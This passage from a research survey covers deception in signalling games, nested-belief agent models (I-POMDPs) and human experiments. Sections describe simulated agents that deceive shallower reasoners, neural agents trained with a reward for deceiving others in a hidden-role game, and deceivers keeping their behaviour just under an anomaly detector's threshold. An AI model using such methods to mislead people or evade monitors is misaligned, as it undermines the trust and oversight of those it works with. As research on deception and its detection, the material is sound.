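In equilibrium, enemies therefore tell their first lies at different points in the first five rounds, and only about 15% of them wait until the fifth. After four true reports, a receiver correctly puts the chance of a lie in round five at a little over one third. Doubling the weight of the big round raises the share of enemies who wait from about 15% to only about 18%, while halving the share of friends lowers it from about 15% to about 7.5%. However large the prize, the enemies who wait can never outnumber the friends. If they did, a receiver would expect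 a lie after a clean record, and an enemy would do better to tell the truth.

Some receivers still fall for the lie in round five. Sobel notes in his later work on definitions that deception can occur in equilibrium because the sender has information that the receiver lacks. But these receivers have allowed for the risk, and on average they trust a sender with a clean record the right amount. Sobel also concludes from his 1985 model that reliable behaviour can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because it earns trust.

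### Inflated claims

In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, if the sender tried to report an exact number, the sender would exaggerate, the receiver would discount the report, and the sender would exaggerate further, without end. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that this escalation stops if some receivers are credulous.

Take an analyst who knows that a share is worth 100 and wants the market's average estimate to be 110. One investor in five is credulous. The other four are sophisticated and know how the analyst talks. Suppose that everyone believes the analyst at first, so it says 110. When the sophisticated investors learn to subtract 10, only the credulous ones still respond to the exaggeration, and the average estimate drops to 102. To bring it back to 110, the analyst has to say 118. Once the sophisticated investors subtract 18, it has to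 say 124.4. Each increase is four fifths of the one before, so the claims approach 150 and go no further. (The path is only an illustration. Kartik and colleagues solve for the point where it ends.)

When the analyst reports 150, the sophisticated investors subtract 50 and estimate 100, the credulous ones estimate 150, and the average is the 110 that the analyst wants. If the analyst reported 160 instead, the two groups would estimate 110 and 160, and the average would rise to 120. Inflation stops at 150 because the credulous investors already overestimate by enough to bring the average to the analyst's target. Without them, the analyst would have to add another full 10 after every round of discounting.

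Write x for the true value, b for the sender's bias and c for the credulous share. The average estimate is (1 − c)x + c × claim, and setting this equal to x + b gives

claim = x + b/c.

The fewer credulous receivers there are, the more the sender misleads each one. If only 5% of investors were credulous, the analyst would have to say 300 to move the market's average by the same 10.

Sophisticated receivers can work out the exact value, because each true value has its own claim, even though every claim is false when taken literally. In the cheap-talk model without credulous receivers, they could learn at most which interval the value lay in. They gain this precision because other investors take the claim at face value, which leaves those investors with an error of 50. In Crawford's model, by contrast, large numbers of sophisticated players on both sides protect the naive.

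A little suspicion doesn't help the naive investors either. Kartik and colleagues allow for receivers who know they might be cheated and discount claims by a rule of thumb, though not by the equilibrium amount. If the naive fifth of the market always subtracts 30, the analyst says 180, and those investors still believe 150.

The sender does worse when it faces a single receiver who may or may not be credulous. The formula for the claim is the same, with c now the probability that the receiver is credulous, but the two responses no longer average out. With a true value of 100 and c at 20%, a sophisticated receiver acts on 100, which is 10 less than the sender wants, and a credulous one acts on 150, which is 40 too much. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the expected gain from one more unit of exaggeration in the first case equals the expected loss in the second, so the sender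 stays at 150. Its expected loss is 400, compared with 100 if the receiver always knew the truth. This happens even when the receiver is not credulous, as long as the sender thinks it could be.

All this assumes that claims can rise without limit. If the scale stops at 200, an analyst who needs to add 50 cannot do so for any share worth more than 150, so the best shares all get the same top claim. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds the same pattern when lying reduces the sender's payoff: the receiver can infer low values exactly, but the highest ones are grouped together. As the scale gets longer, the grouped values make up a smaller fraction of the whole. A related model by Ying Chen also has a limited scale but adds some honest senders. Its outcome approaches the most informative of Crawford and Sobel's interval equilibria as the proportion of naive players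 approaches zero.

To subtract the right amount, sophisticated receivers must also know both the sender's bias and the proportion of receivers who are credulous. An investor who thinks that a quarter of the market is credulous subtracts 40 instead of the correct 50, and so overvalues the share by 10. Kartik and colleagues also acknowledge that less informative equilibria can exist beside the one they study.

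Their model can explain why analysts' recommendations, as in the Blodget case, are too optimistic and still mislead some investors. It also suggests why a bank might not voluntarily separate its research from its investment business. The bank profits from the bias when some investors are credulous. If every investor saw through the bias, it would only damage the bank's credibility, and the bank would want the separation.

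### Knowing only the average

Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, model receivers with only coarse knowledge of the sender's strategy. Such a receiver groups several situations together, knows the sender's average behaviour across them, which the model requires to be correct, and assumes that the sender behaves that way in each. The buyer who knew only that a seller lied about one faulty lot in ten made this assumption, and so trusted the seller too much on the large lots.

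Deception then also requires the receiver to distinguish between kinds of sender but not between situations. The receiver treats behaviour as a sign of character and overlooks the circumstances, a tendency psychologists call the fundamental attribution error.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, illustrate this with the belief that people who look you in the eye are honest. Suppose that one person in five is honest and enjoys eye contact. The others are manipulative and find it slightly unpleasant, so they avoid it unless they have something to gain, which happens in one encounter in ten. On average, then, honest people always make eye contact and manipulative people do so 10% of the time. Someone who knows only these averages and meets a steady gaze puts the chance of honesty at

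0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 71%.

But whenever there is something to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so it is not evidence and the right figure is still 20%. The averages are accurate because most encounters offer nothing to gain. If half of all encounters offered a gain, the same calculation would give only 33%, and the trick would probably stop working.

In the twenty-round game, a sender can tell the truth on small matters in order to be believed on a large one. Suppose the receiver knows that friends never lie and that enemies lie half the time, and assumes that an enemy has a one-half chance of lying in every round. Each true report then doubles the receiver's odds that the sender is a friend.

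| Round, after only true reports | Chance that the sender is a friend | Chance of a lie in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 (counts five times) | 80% | 10% |

An enemy that tells the truth four times and then lies earns 0.36 in the first four rounds and 4.05 in the fifth, for a total of 4.41. An enemy that lies in round one reveals that it is an enemy and earns 2.36 over the same five rounds. Every enemy that understands how the receiver thinks will therefore wait to lie.

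After round five the enemy has no reputation left to protect, so it mixes truth and lies over the remaining fifteen rounds. If it lies in nine of them, it has lied in ten of the twenty rounds overall. The receiver's estimate that enemies lie half the time is therefore still correct, and more experience of the same kind will not lead the receiver to revise it.

Ettinger and Jehiel also work out an equilibrium in which only a quarter of the enemies and a quarter of the receivers are fully rational. The other enemies don't see that their messages affect later trust, and lie at random. The rational enemies all wait until round five to lie. In that round, 92% of the enemies who haven't yet lied will do so, and the chance of a lie from any sender who hasn't yet lied, friend or enemy, is exactly one half. The coarse receiver puts it at 10%. A rational receiver acts like a coarse one for the first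 four rounds so that the enemy can't identify it, then ignores the round-five message because it knows the correct probability. Waiting is still worthwhile for the rational enemy because three quarters of receivers are coarse.

Mistaken pictures of this kind can also make a player lose more than it had to. Ettinger and Jehiel describe a two-round zero-sum game against an opponent who is equally likely to be simple or clever. The simple type makes the same move in both rounds, while the clever type opens with that move and then switches. The player knows that the clever type makes the move half the time on average, so after seeing it once, the player raises the probability it assigns to the simple type from one half to two thirds, even though both types always open with that move. The player loses 10 on average, but could have limited its average loss to about 7.8 against any opponent by mixing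 its moves. In Crawford's model, only players with fixed habits do worse than they could have guaranteed themselves, whereas this player chooses its best move at every step, given what it believes.

Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, applies the idea to probation at work. An employer knows how hard patient and impatient employees work on average, but not how their effort depends on supervision. All employees would rather pursue their own projects, and a fully rational employer would supervise them closely after probation however they had behaved during it. The employer with the coarse picture takes hard work during probation as a sign that an employee is hard-working, and gives that employee freedom afterwards. Patient employees understand this, so they work hard until probation ends and then stop.

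Jehiel gives three reasons why someone might know only averages: others may pass on nothing more detailed, some distinctions may be more noticeable than others, or people may pool cases to make learning easier. The first is common. For example, a buyer can often look up a seller's overall rating but not its record on expensive items. Jehiel himself says that almost every application simply assumes how the receiver groups situations. This is a weakness because the grouping matters a great deal. A receiver in the twenty-round game who kept a separate tally for round five would soon learn what enemies with clean records do there.

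### Playing different games

The coarse receiver knows that enemies exist and that they lie, but a more deeply mistaken receiver is wrong about the game itself. Conflict analysts call a situation a *hypergame* when each player has its own view of who is playing, what they can do and what they want. In the simplest case, each player assumes its view is the only one. In a more complex case, one player knows that the other sees a different game, solves that game to predict the other's move, and chooses its own move based on the game it believes is real.

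Suppose the buyer in the market for sound and faulty goods mistakes the seller for an adviser on a fixed fee. In the buyer's version of the game, the adviser could call a faulty item sound but would gain nothing by it, so the buyer accepts the description and pays. The seller in fact keeps the price of every sale and knows about the buyer's mistake, so the seller calls every item sound. Someone who analysed only the true game would predict no trade.

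Ordinary game theory can handle a buyer who is unsure about the seller's motives. A buyer who thought there was a 30% chance that the seller depended on sales for income and always lied would still buy, but a few bad purchases would raise its estimate. The buyer in the hypergame considers only one kind of seller, so it has no alternative to shift its belief toward.

In a *game with unawareness*, the receiver's version of the game leaves out the sender's option to lie. The first fireflies to meet a predator that imitated their mating flash were in this position. A seller who knows about lying can reason about a buyer who does not, but the buyer cannot reason about what the seller knows because the buyer has no concept of lying.

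Ignoring the possibility of a false label affects what a buyer does as well as what it believes. A buyer who expects just 5% of faulty goods to be labelled "sound" knows that about 7% of its purchases will be bad. It would pay up to 3.50 per item for an inspection that saves it the price of 50 on each bad one. A buyer who assumes the label is never wrong would see no point in an inspection, a guarantee or a second opinion.

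### After the first discovered lie

These receivers can look alike until a message turns out to be false, at which point they differ in how they interpret it.

| Receiver's picture of the sender | What it concludes from a discovered lie | How it treats the next message |
|---|---|---|
| May be a friend or an enemy; knows when enemies lie | The sender is an enemy | Ignores it |
| May be a friend or an enemy; knows only how often enemies lie | The sender is an enemy | Ignores it, but trusts the next sender with a clean record |
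| Always inflates by a known amount | Nothing new | Subtracts that amount |
| Always truthful (credulous receiver) | Nothing, because its rule is fixed | Believes it |
| Has no motive to lie | The sender made a mistake, or has another motive | Believes it unless it can imagine such a motive |
| Cannot lie (unaware receiver) | Something other than a lie went wrong | Believes it unless it comes to expect such errors |

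In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, the coarse receiver and the fully rational one both disregard a sender after catching it in a lie. One lie is enough because friends in this game never say anything false. The coarse receiver errs only in how it interprets a record with no lies, and catching one liar does not correct that error. Kartik and colleagues mention a model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which even an honest sender has imperfect information and could make a false report, so such a report is weaker evidence of dishonesty.

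Honest error also shows why it matters so much whether a receiver gives lying a small probability or none. Suppose the buyer deals repeatedly with one seller. An honest seller calls 5% of its faulty goods sound by mistake, while a liar calls all of them sound. A liar is then 20 times as likely as an honest seller to call a faulty item sound. Both are equally likely to call a sound item sound, so a sound item described as sound doesn't change the buyer's opinion of the seller.

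A buyer who starts with a 1% probability that the seller is a liar has odds of 1 to 99. Each bad purchase multiplies those odds by 20.

| Faulty items bought as "sound" | Chance that the seller is a liar | Share of faulty goods the buyer expects to hear called "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 17% | 21% |
| 2 | 80% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% |

The buyer stops buying when the figure in the last column passes two thirds, the break-even point of this market, which happens after the second bad purchase. Against a seller who always lies, reaching that point takes between three and four encounters on average and costs the buyer about 33 in total.

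A buyer who gives the liar a probability of zero starts with odds of 0 to 100. Each bad purchase multiplies those odds by 20, but they stay at zero however many there are. The buyer goes on expecting 5% of faulty goods to be mislabelled, keeps paying, and loses 10 per encounter for as long as the seller continues. After a hundred encounters, the buyer has lost about 1,000 and attributed some sixty bad purchases to honest mistakes. So many honest mistakes are so unlikely that a buyer who had considered any other explanation would have rejected this one long before.

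If honest sellers never make mistakes, the two buyers' beliefs diverge even sooner. The first false label proves to the 1% buyer that the seller is a liar. The other buyer's picture rules out false labels, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero, which gives no answer. That buyer has to get a new picture from somewhere else, perhaps from another buyer who explains what sellers do, and assign new probabilities to the possibilities in it.

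The unaware buyer can protect itself without considering that the seller might lie, provided it is unsure how often sellers make mistakes. After enough bad purchases, it will conclude that this seller makes many mistakes and stop buying from it. This works as long as the seller lies about everything. If the seller lies only about large lots, the buyer has no reason to examine those separately, because it assumes that mistakes are unrelated to what the seller stands to gain. It will learn only the seller's average error rate and will keep trusting the seller too much on large lots.

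## Nested-belief models: deceiving an agent that reasons one level lower

A receiver can also misjudge a sender because the sender reasons in more layers than the receiver can represent. Computer scientists study this case with the *interactive POMDP*, a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. It models how one agent forms beliefs about another agent that is forming beliefs about it. Researchers can run the model to see at which depth of reasoning deception appears.

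### Beliefs about an agent that has beliefs

An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes a single agent that cannot directly see the *state* of its world. After each action, the agent receives an observation, updates the probability it gives to each state, and uses those probabilities to choose the next action with the highest expected long-run reward.

The interactive version makes the other agent part of what the first is unsure about. It describes that agent by a *type*, which combines what the agent wants and can perceive with what it currently believes. The first agent keeps a probability for every combination of a state and a type. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, give the rule for revising these probabilities after the other agent acts. For each combination,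 the agent multiplies

old belief × chance that this type would act as observed × chance that the state changes as supposed × chance that the type's own beliefs change as supposed

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Because of the last factor, the agent has to keep track of how the other's mind changes during the encounter. If only the other agent's aims are in doubt, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule over types. Writing θ for a type and b(θ) for the belief in it,

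new b(θ) = b(θ) × P(action | θ) / (the sum of the same product over all types).

A type's beliefs may concern the first agent, whose own type also includes beliefs, so the nesting must be limited to a finite depth. An agent at depth −1 does not model other agents and treats them as part of the environment. An agent at depth 0 assumes the other is at depth −1, an agent at depth 1 assumes the other is at depth 0, and so on.

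In this scheme, an agent at depth k cannot represent an opponent at depth k + 1. That opponent chooses its moves by simulating the depth-k agent completely, including the agent's list of possible opponents. To add the deeper opponent to its list, the agent would need a complete model of itself inside its model of the opponent. That inner copy would need the same list, and so on without end. The agent therefore assigns the deeper opponent a probability of zero from the start, as the unaware buyer does with the dishonest seller, and attributes whatever the opponent does to one of the simpler types on its list.

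The restriction comes from building models in layers. A receiver without these layers can still detect lies by ordinary inference if it includes "liar" among the sender's possible types. In equilibrium, each player knows the other's strategy without simulating the other's reasoning.

### A buyer that hides its tastes

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, use a small market to show how agents behave at each depth of reasoning. The buyer says nothing, but its first choice serves as a message to the seller, so the buyer can deceive the seller without lying.

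The buyer starts between an apple and an orange, walks to one and eats it. It loses utility equal to the distance it walks. The seller knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes. It watches the choice, then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10. The two distances also add up to 10, as do the two prices.

Suppose the apple is 7 steps away and the orange 3, and the buyer values the apple at 7.5 and the orange at 2.5. (This example omits the randomness that the simulations add to the buyer's choices.) A buyer at depth −1 takes the apple, because the apple brings a gain of 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 and the orange would bring a loss of 0.5. A seller at depth 0 reasons that only someone who values an apple at more than 7 would walk 7 steps for it, so it charges 7. The buyer pays, gains another 0.5, and ends with a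 total gain of 1.

A buyer at depth 1 works through the seller's reasoning before it moves, then takes the orange at a loss of 0.5. The seller wrongly concludes that the apple is worth less than 7 to this buyer. To maximise its expected revenue from the orange, the seller prices it at 5, which leaves a price of 5 for the apple. The buyer then buys the apple and gains 2.5, for a net gain of 2.

In the simulations, the deception was strongest when one fruit was very close. When the apple was at most 2 steps away, the depth-1 buyer took it almost regardless of its tastes. A buyer that wanted oranges did this to get them cheaply later.

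A seller at depth 2 expects this, and its response is more selective than disbelief. It ignores the choice of a very close apple, which every buyer would make. But it reads the choice of a distant apple as stronger evidence than the depth-0 seller does, because a buyer with only a moderate liking for apples would have bluffed with the orange. The table continues the example with the apple 7 steps away. (Alon and colleagues stop at a depth-3 buyer, so the last price extends their pattern by one step.)

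| Buyer's depth | Takes the apple only if it is worth more than | Information in the buyer's choice | Apple price then set by a seller one level deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | 0.88 bits | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.72 bits | 8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 0.61 bits | 8.5 |

Each new level of buyer moves its threshold half as far as the previous level did, so the thresholds approach 9 but never pass it. The buyer's average gain shrinks faster than these movements. If all tastes are equally likely, a depth-1 buyer facing the depth-0 seller earns 0.1 more on average than a naive buyer would, while a depth-3 buyer facing the depth-2 seller earns only 0.025 more than a depth-1 buyer would.

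The noisy simulations show the same pattern, except that the depth-1 buyer switched to the apple at a value of about 7.5 instead of 8. Alon and colleagues found that the buyer's first choice revealed much less about its tastes at depth 1 than at depth −1, and slightly less still at depth 3 for some distances. The seller's beliefs moved less at depth 2 than at depth 0, and did not move at all when the chosen fruit was very close. The gap between the buyer the seller imagined and the buyer it actually faced was large for the depth-0 seller and much smaller for the depth-2 seller.

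Scepticism does not recover everything the seller lost. In the example, the buyer who values the apple at 7.5 can still take the orange and pay only 5, because the depth-2 seller, though it no longer holds a false belief, cannot tell this buyer from one who really prefers oranges.

These buyers deceive because they maximise their own reward and model a seller whose interests conflict with theirs, not because anyone programmed them to deceive. When two agents share a goal, an agent that can predict the other's beliefs usually has a reason to reveal what it knows.

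### Noticing an opponent that fits no model

Bayes' rule lets an agent compare the explanations on its list, but not check whether the best of them is any good. In their 2024 paper, Alon and colleagues add such a check. They call the result the ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph, which they use to label opponents outside the agent's model.

Their main example is a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

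The receiver is at depth 0 and knows of three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are bargainers, which open near zero and raise the offer after each refusal. One bargainer insists on keeping at least 0.1 of the unit, and the other at least 0.5. The receiver refuses a bargainer's low offers to push them up, but accepts every offer from a random sender because refusing would not change the next one.

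A sender at depth 1 takes advantage of this by opening with a fairly generous offer, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is making offers at random. The sender then lowers its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

Suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with probability 1/11, so this sequence is as likely as any other sequence of twelve offers, and a receiver using Bayes' rule detects nothing wrong. Yet the receiver has collected 1.6 when it expected about 6, and a random sender would produce a total that low in only about one in 100,000 games.

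The detector makes two checks on each type in the receiver's list:

- **Typical behaviour.** If the type's moves don't depend on one another, the receiver compares how often each move occurred with how often the type would make it. Otherwise it simulates many games against the type, compresses each record of moves with the file-compression program gzip, and checks whether the real record compresses about as well. Too many repeated offers make a record compress too well.
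- **Expected reward.** The receiver compares its total earnings with its earnings in the simulated games.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game, assuming that agents do not change type. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it concludes that it cannot model its opponent and stops using its beliefs about the opponent to plan.

The receiver then needs a response that works against an opponent it does not understand. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, a policy known as a *grim trigger*. This costs the receiver money too, but it deters senders as long as they know about the policy, for example because they can simulate the receiver and foresee the refusals.

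With the detector in place, the depth-1 senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and keep the receiver's total within a plausible range. At one detector setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The receiver did not always earn more, however. Against the sender that insisted on 0.1, some settings left the receiver's earnings about the same as without a detector, while others cut them by more than half. The sender that insisted on 0.5 would deal only when the detector's settings were loose.

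The second test is a zero-sum game, also of twelve rounds. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random and used in every round. In the case relevant here, only the row player knows which table was chosen, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end.

| Row player's gain | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
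| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A naive row player, who expects random columns, plays top in table 1 and bottom in table 2. A depth-0 column player therefore takes "top" as a sign of table 1 and plays middle, which limits its loss to zero. A depth-1 row player who holds table 1 opens with bottom, so the column player wrongly infers table 2, plays left, and loses 4.

A column player at depth 2 recognises table 1 from the false signal and plays right against the bottom row, so the row player loses 2 each time. The row player's model does not include such an opponent, so it attributes the strange choices to random error and keeps sending the false signal.

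Alon and colleagues gave this row player the detector. It detected that no depth-0 opponent would behave this way and chose the row with the better worst case, which is the top row in table 1. The column player's best reply was then the middle column, and both players got zero. An honest row player would also have chosen the top row.

The detector limits deception but does not eliminate it. An opponent that can simulate the receiver can predict when the detector will fire and keep its behavior just below the threshold. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. They also mention that an opponent could behave well until there is no time left to punish it, then betray the receiver.

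### The price of suspicion

A detector strict enough to catch a skilled imitator also flags some of the honest agents being imitated. Against a truly random sender, strict settings made the receiver quit games in which it would have earned about 0.5 per round by accepting everything.

Excluding a type permanently makes false alarms more likely over time. Suppose each round's check wrongly fails an honest opponent 5% of the time. If the checks were independent, 46% of honest opponents would fail at least one by round twelve. The real checks use overlapping evidence, so the figure would be lower, but a longer game still gives more chances for a mistake that the receiver cannot undo.

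The detector treats a mismatch as a sign of the opponent's depth, but the alarm can also go off because the receiver started with the wrong idea of how honest partners behave. It can also go off when the opponent is shallower than the receiver expects, because such an opponent fits no model on the list. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of fit and extending the list to cover all lower depths.

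Even without a detector, agents can be too suspicious if they overestimate how deeply their partners reason. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulations in which overly cautious agents came to believe that a guileless partner was trying to trick them, and lost rewards as a result. It proposes that paranoia may come from reading strategy into sincere behaviour rather than from a weak grasp of other minds.

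The fruit market shows how such a loss arises. A naive buyer who values the apple at 7.5 walks 7 steps to get it. A seller at depth 0 charges 7 for the next apple and sells it. A seller at depth 2 thinks only a buyer who values apples above 8 would walk that far, so it charges 8 for the apple and 2 for the orange. The buyer takes the orange, and the seller earns 2 instead of 7. Across all naive buyers who walk to the apple, the depth-2 seller averages 6 per sale and the depth-0 seller averages 7.

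### What a listener believes after a lie

Logicians who study lying usually leave out probabilities and track only what each agent believes. In their models, each agent has a set of situations it cannot rule out and believes whatever is true in all of them. When a listener accepts a message, it rules out the situations in which the message is false.

van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, separates lying from bluffing, in which the speaker is unsure whether what she says is true. He then distinguishes three kinds of listener. They differ only when a lie contradicts something the listener already believes, as when a seller calls a machine sound.

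| Listener | Has no opinion about the machine | Already believes the machine is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes it is sound | Accepts the claim and ends up with contradictory beliefs |
| Sceptical | Believes it is sound | Rejects the claim |
| Belief-revising | Believes it is sound | Drops the old belief and believes it is sound |

Even the sceptical listener believes every lie that it has no prior reason to reject. It does not estimate how often speakers lie, so until a statement contradicts what it believes, it in effect assumes that they never lie.

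It is harder to predict whether someone will believe a lie about what the liar knows. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch uses, Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, zero or above, and both know that their numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Suppose Anne immediately lies and says "I know your number." Bill thinks she has 2 or 4, and she could not know his number with either, so he cannot consistently believe her. If Bill had 1, he would think she had 0 or 2. She could know his number only if she had 0, so he would wrongly conclude that she did. Anne cannot tell in advance whether Bill will believe her, because she knows only that he has 1 or 3.

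A lie can also give the liar information. Suppose instead that Anne truthfully says she does not know Bill's number, which shows that she does not have 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne believes him and infers that he has 1, since he could not know her number if he had 3. She mistakenly announces that she now knows his number. She could have drawn that conclusion only if she had 2, so Bill learns her number from her reply, which makes his earlier claim true.

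These logics let agents nest beliefs to any depth. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) add the limit that an agent reasoning at order *m* can attribute only orders below *m* to others. Unlike the agents in the fruit market, the agent may be unsure which of those lower orders another agent uses.

A lie can mislead a listener only if the listener reasons at a high enough order to understand it. In one example, an agent knows that a statement *p* is true but falsely says that she does not believe it. The listener reasons at order 0 and cannot represent anyone else's beliefs, so the lie leaves it as unsure about *p* as before.

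That protection depends on what a shallow listener does with a statement it cannot fully represent. Top and colleagues also consider listeners who drop the part that is too deep for them. Such a listener would hear "I believe that *p* is false" as "*p* is false", and the lie would work. The logic does not show which treatment is closer to how people behave.

### Learning to hide a role

The buyers and senders in these simulations used exact models of their opponents to work out how to deceive them. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained neural networks to deceive in a game too complicated for such models. The game, Rescue the General, resembles party games such as Werewolf, in which players hide which side they are on.

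In the main scenario, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and kill the general. One green player only wants to cut down trees. Nobody knows anyone else's team at the start, and each player sees only a few tiles around itself. Players cannot talk, but their actions reveal their teams.

The researchers rewarded the red player for misleading the others about its team. The reward uses the ratio

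ρ = (chance that a red player would take this action) / (average chance over all teams, weighted by what the observer believes).

By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies its belief that the player is red by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the player seem less likely to be red.

Suppose a blue observer thinks the player has a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. In this position, red players would shoot towards the general 50% of the time, and green and blue players 5% of the time. Shooting makes ρ about 3.6, raises the observer's estimate that the player is red to 71%, and gives the player a bonus of −1.27. Red and blue players would walk towards a tree 10% of the time, and green players 60% of the time. Walking there makes ρ 0.5, lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, and gives the player a bonus of 0.69.

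The formula depends on what the observer thinks the player knows. If blue doesn't realise that red can see the general, red's shot towards him reveals little to blue. Each agent therefore learned to predict how others would interpret its actions. Aitchison and colleagues modelled beliefs only up to the second order, citing earlier work in which further levels added little.

They compared four agents trained with the bonus for red and four trained without it. The bonus made up roughly a quarter of red's reward in initial tests. They state in their abstract that it was effective at deceiving the other agents and improved the deceiver's performance in the game. The researchers rewarded deception directly, whereas in the fruit market it emerged by itself. During training, the agents learned to predict others' beliefs by checking their guesses against the other networks' actual outputs, feedback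 that a deceiver outside the laboratory would rarely get.

### The limits of depth

Deeper reasoning requires much more computation. According to Alon and colleagues, an agent that reasons at depth *k* and considers *n* opponent models has to solve *nᵏ* planning problems. With ten models, that is 10 problems at depth 1 and 1,000 at depth 3. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi classed the task as PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Exact solutions are therefore feasible only for small games, and most earlier studies of this kind stopped at depth 2.

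The results also depend on how the lowest level is defined, as they do in Crawford's model. In the ultimatum game, the deceptive sender could hide only because the researchers included a random sender, who might make any sequence of offers, among the types the receiver considered. If the receiver had considered only bargainers, the deceptive sender would have needed another way to hide.

Reasoning one level deeper than the victim helps a deceiver only if its model of the victim is right. The simulated deceivers knew the payoffs, the victim's starting beliefs, and how random its choices were. A deceiver that has these wrong may lose reward on a bluff and gain nothing from it. For example, the buyer who takes the unwanted orange loses 0.5 immediately, and recovers it only if the seller draws the expected conclusion and lowers the price of the apple.

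Whether deeper reasoning remains worthwhile depends partly on its cost. Heller and Mohlin (2020), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model a population in which individuals with greater cognitive ability can deceive less able opponents about their preferences and intentions in some encounters, but bear a cost for that ability. Under some mild assumptions, they find that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the fruit market, the step from depth 1 to depth 3 brings in only a quarter as much as the step from depth −1 to depth 1, and computing costs rise with each level, so a buyer would soon reach the point where more depth costs more than it earns.

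## Experiments with human players

In a laboratory, researchers know the truth and set the payoffs, so they can count lies and compare the actual lying rate with the rate that receivers assume. They can also see whether mistaken receivers lose money and whether those receivers learn from the loss.

### Exaggeration on a five-point scale

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) based an experiment on the Blodget case. Merrill Lynch's analysts rated stocks on a five-point scale, and according to court documents that Crawford quotes, Blodget never gave an internet stock either of the two worst ratings between 1999 and 2001. In the experiment, the sender learns a true number from 1 to 5 and reports a number to the receiver. The receiver wants their decision to match the true number, while the sender wants it to equal the true number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2.

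Suppose the five numbers are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the distance. In equilibrium, a sender with no bias can reveal the number exactly, a sender with a bias of 1 can reveal at most whether the number is 1, and a sender with a bias of 2 can reveal nothing. When the bias is 1, a receiver who hears that the number is higher than 1 chooses 3.5, the average of the other four. A sender who holds a 1 wants a decision of 2, which is closer to 1 than to 3.5, so this sender tells the truth. A sender who holds a 2 also tells the truth, because they want a decision of 3, which is closer to 3.5 than to 1.

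People reveal more than that. Senders overstate, in the direction that would help them if the receiver believed every word, but their messages still carry more information than equilibrium allows. Receivers, for their part, believe too much. Level-k reasoning can produce all of this. With a bias of 1, senders at the first few steps say the following:

| True number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
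| Sender at step 0 says | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sender at step 1 says | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sender at step 2 says | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The sender at step 1 expects to be believed and adds its bias. A receiver at step 1 expects this and subtracts 1, except after a 5, which could mean 4 or 5. The sender at step 2 expects the subtraction and adds 2 where the scale has room. A receiver who knew the sender was at step 1 could identify the true number exactly if it was 1, 2 or 3. A receiver who takes fewer steps than the sender chooses a number that is too high. For example, when the true number is 1, a step-2 sender says "3" and a step-1 receiver chooses 2.

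Another possible explanation for the senders' behaviour is that they reason perfectly well but dislike telling large lies, and so exaggerate less than they profitably could. In Kartik's model of costly lying, receivers can infer low values exactly while the highest values share the top message. The step-1 row has the same pattern, so messages alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The receivers' errors are more informative, because if senders merely disliked lying and everybody understood this, receivers would subtract the right amount.

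### Telling the truth until it matters

Ettinger and Jehiel tested their twenty-round game, in which the fifth round counts five times as much as any other, in a laboratory in Paris. The main sessions had 417 subjects, mostly undergraduates. In a standard session, eight people played the enemies, two computer programs played the friends who never lie, and ten people played the receivers. The subjects played the whole game five times, with new random partners each time.

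The software made each human sender lie nine, ten or eleven times in the twenty rounds, so senders chose when to lie but had almost no control over how often. Receivers knew that people lied half the time on average and that one sender in five was a machine. The instructions did not tell receivers that human senders earned more when receivers were wrong.

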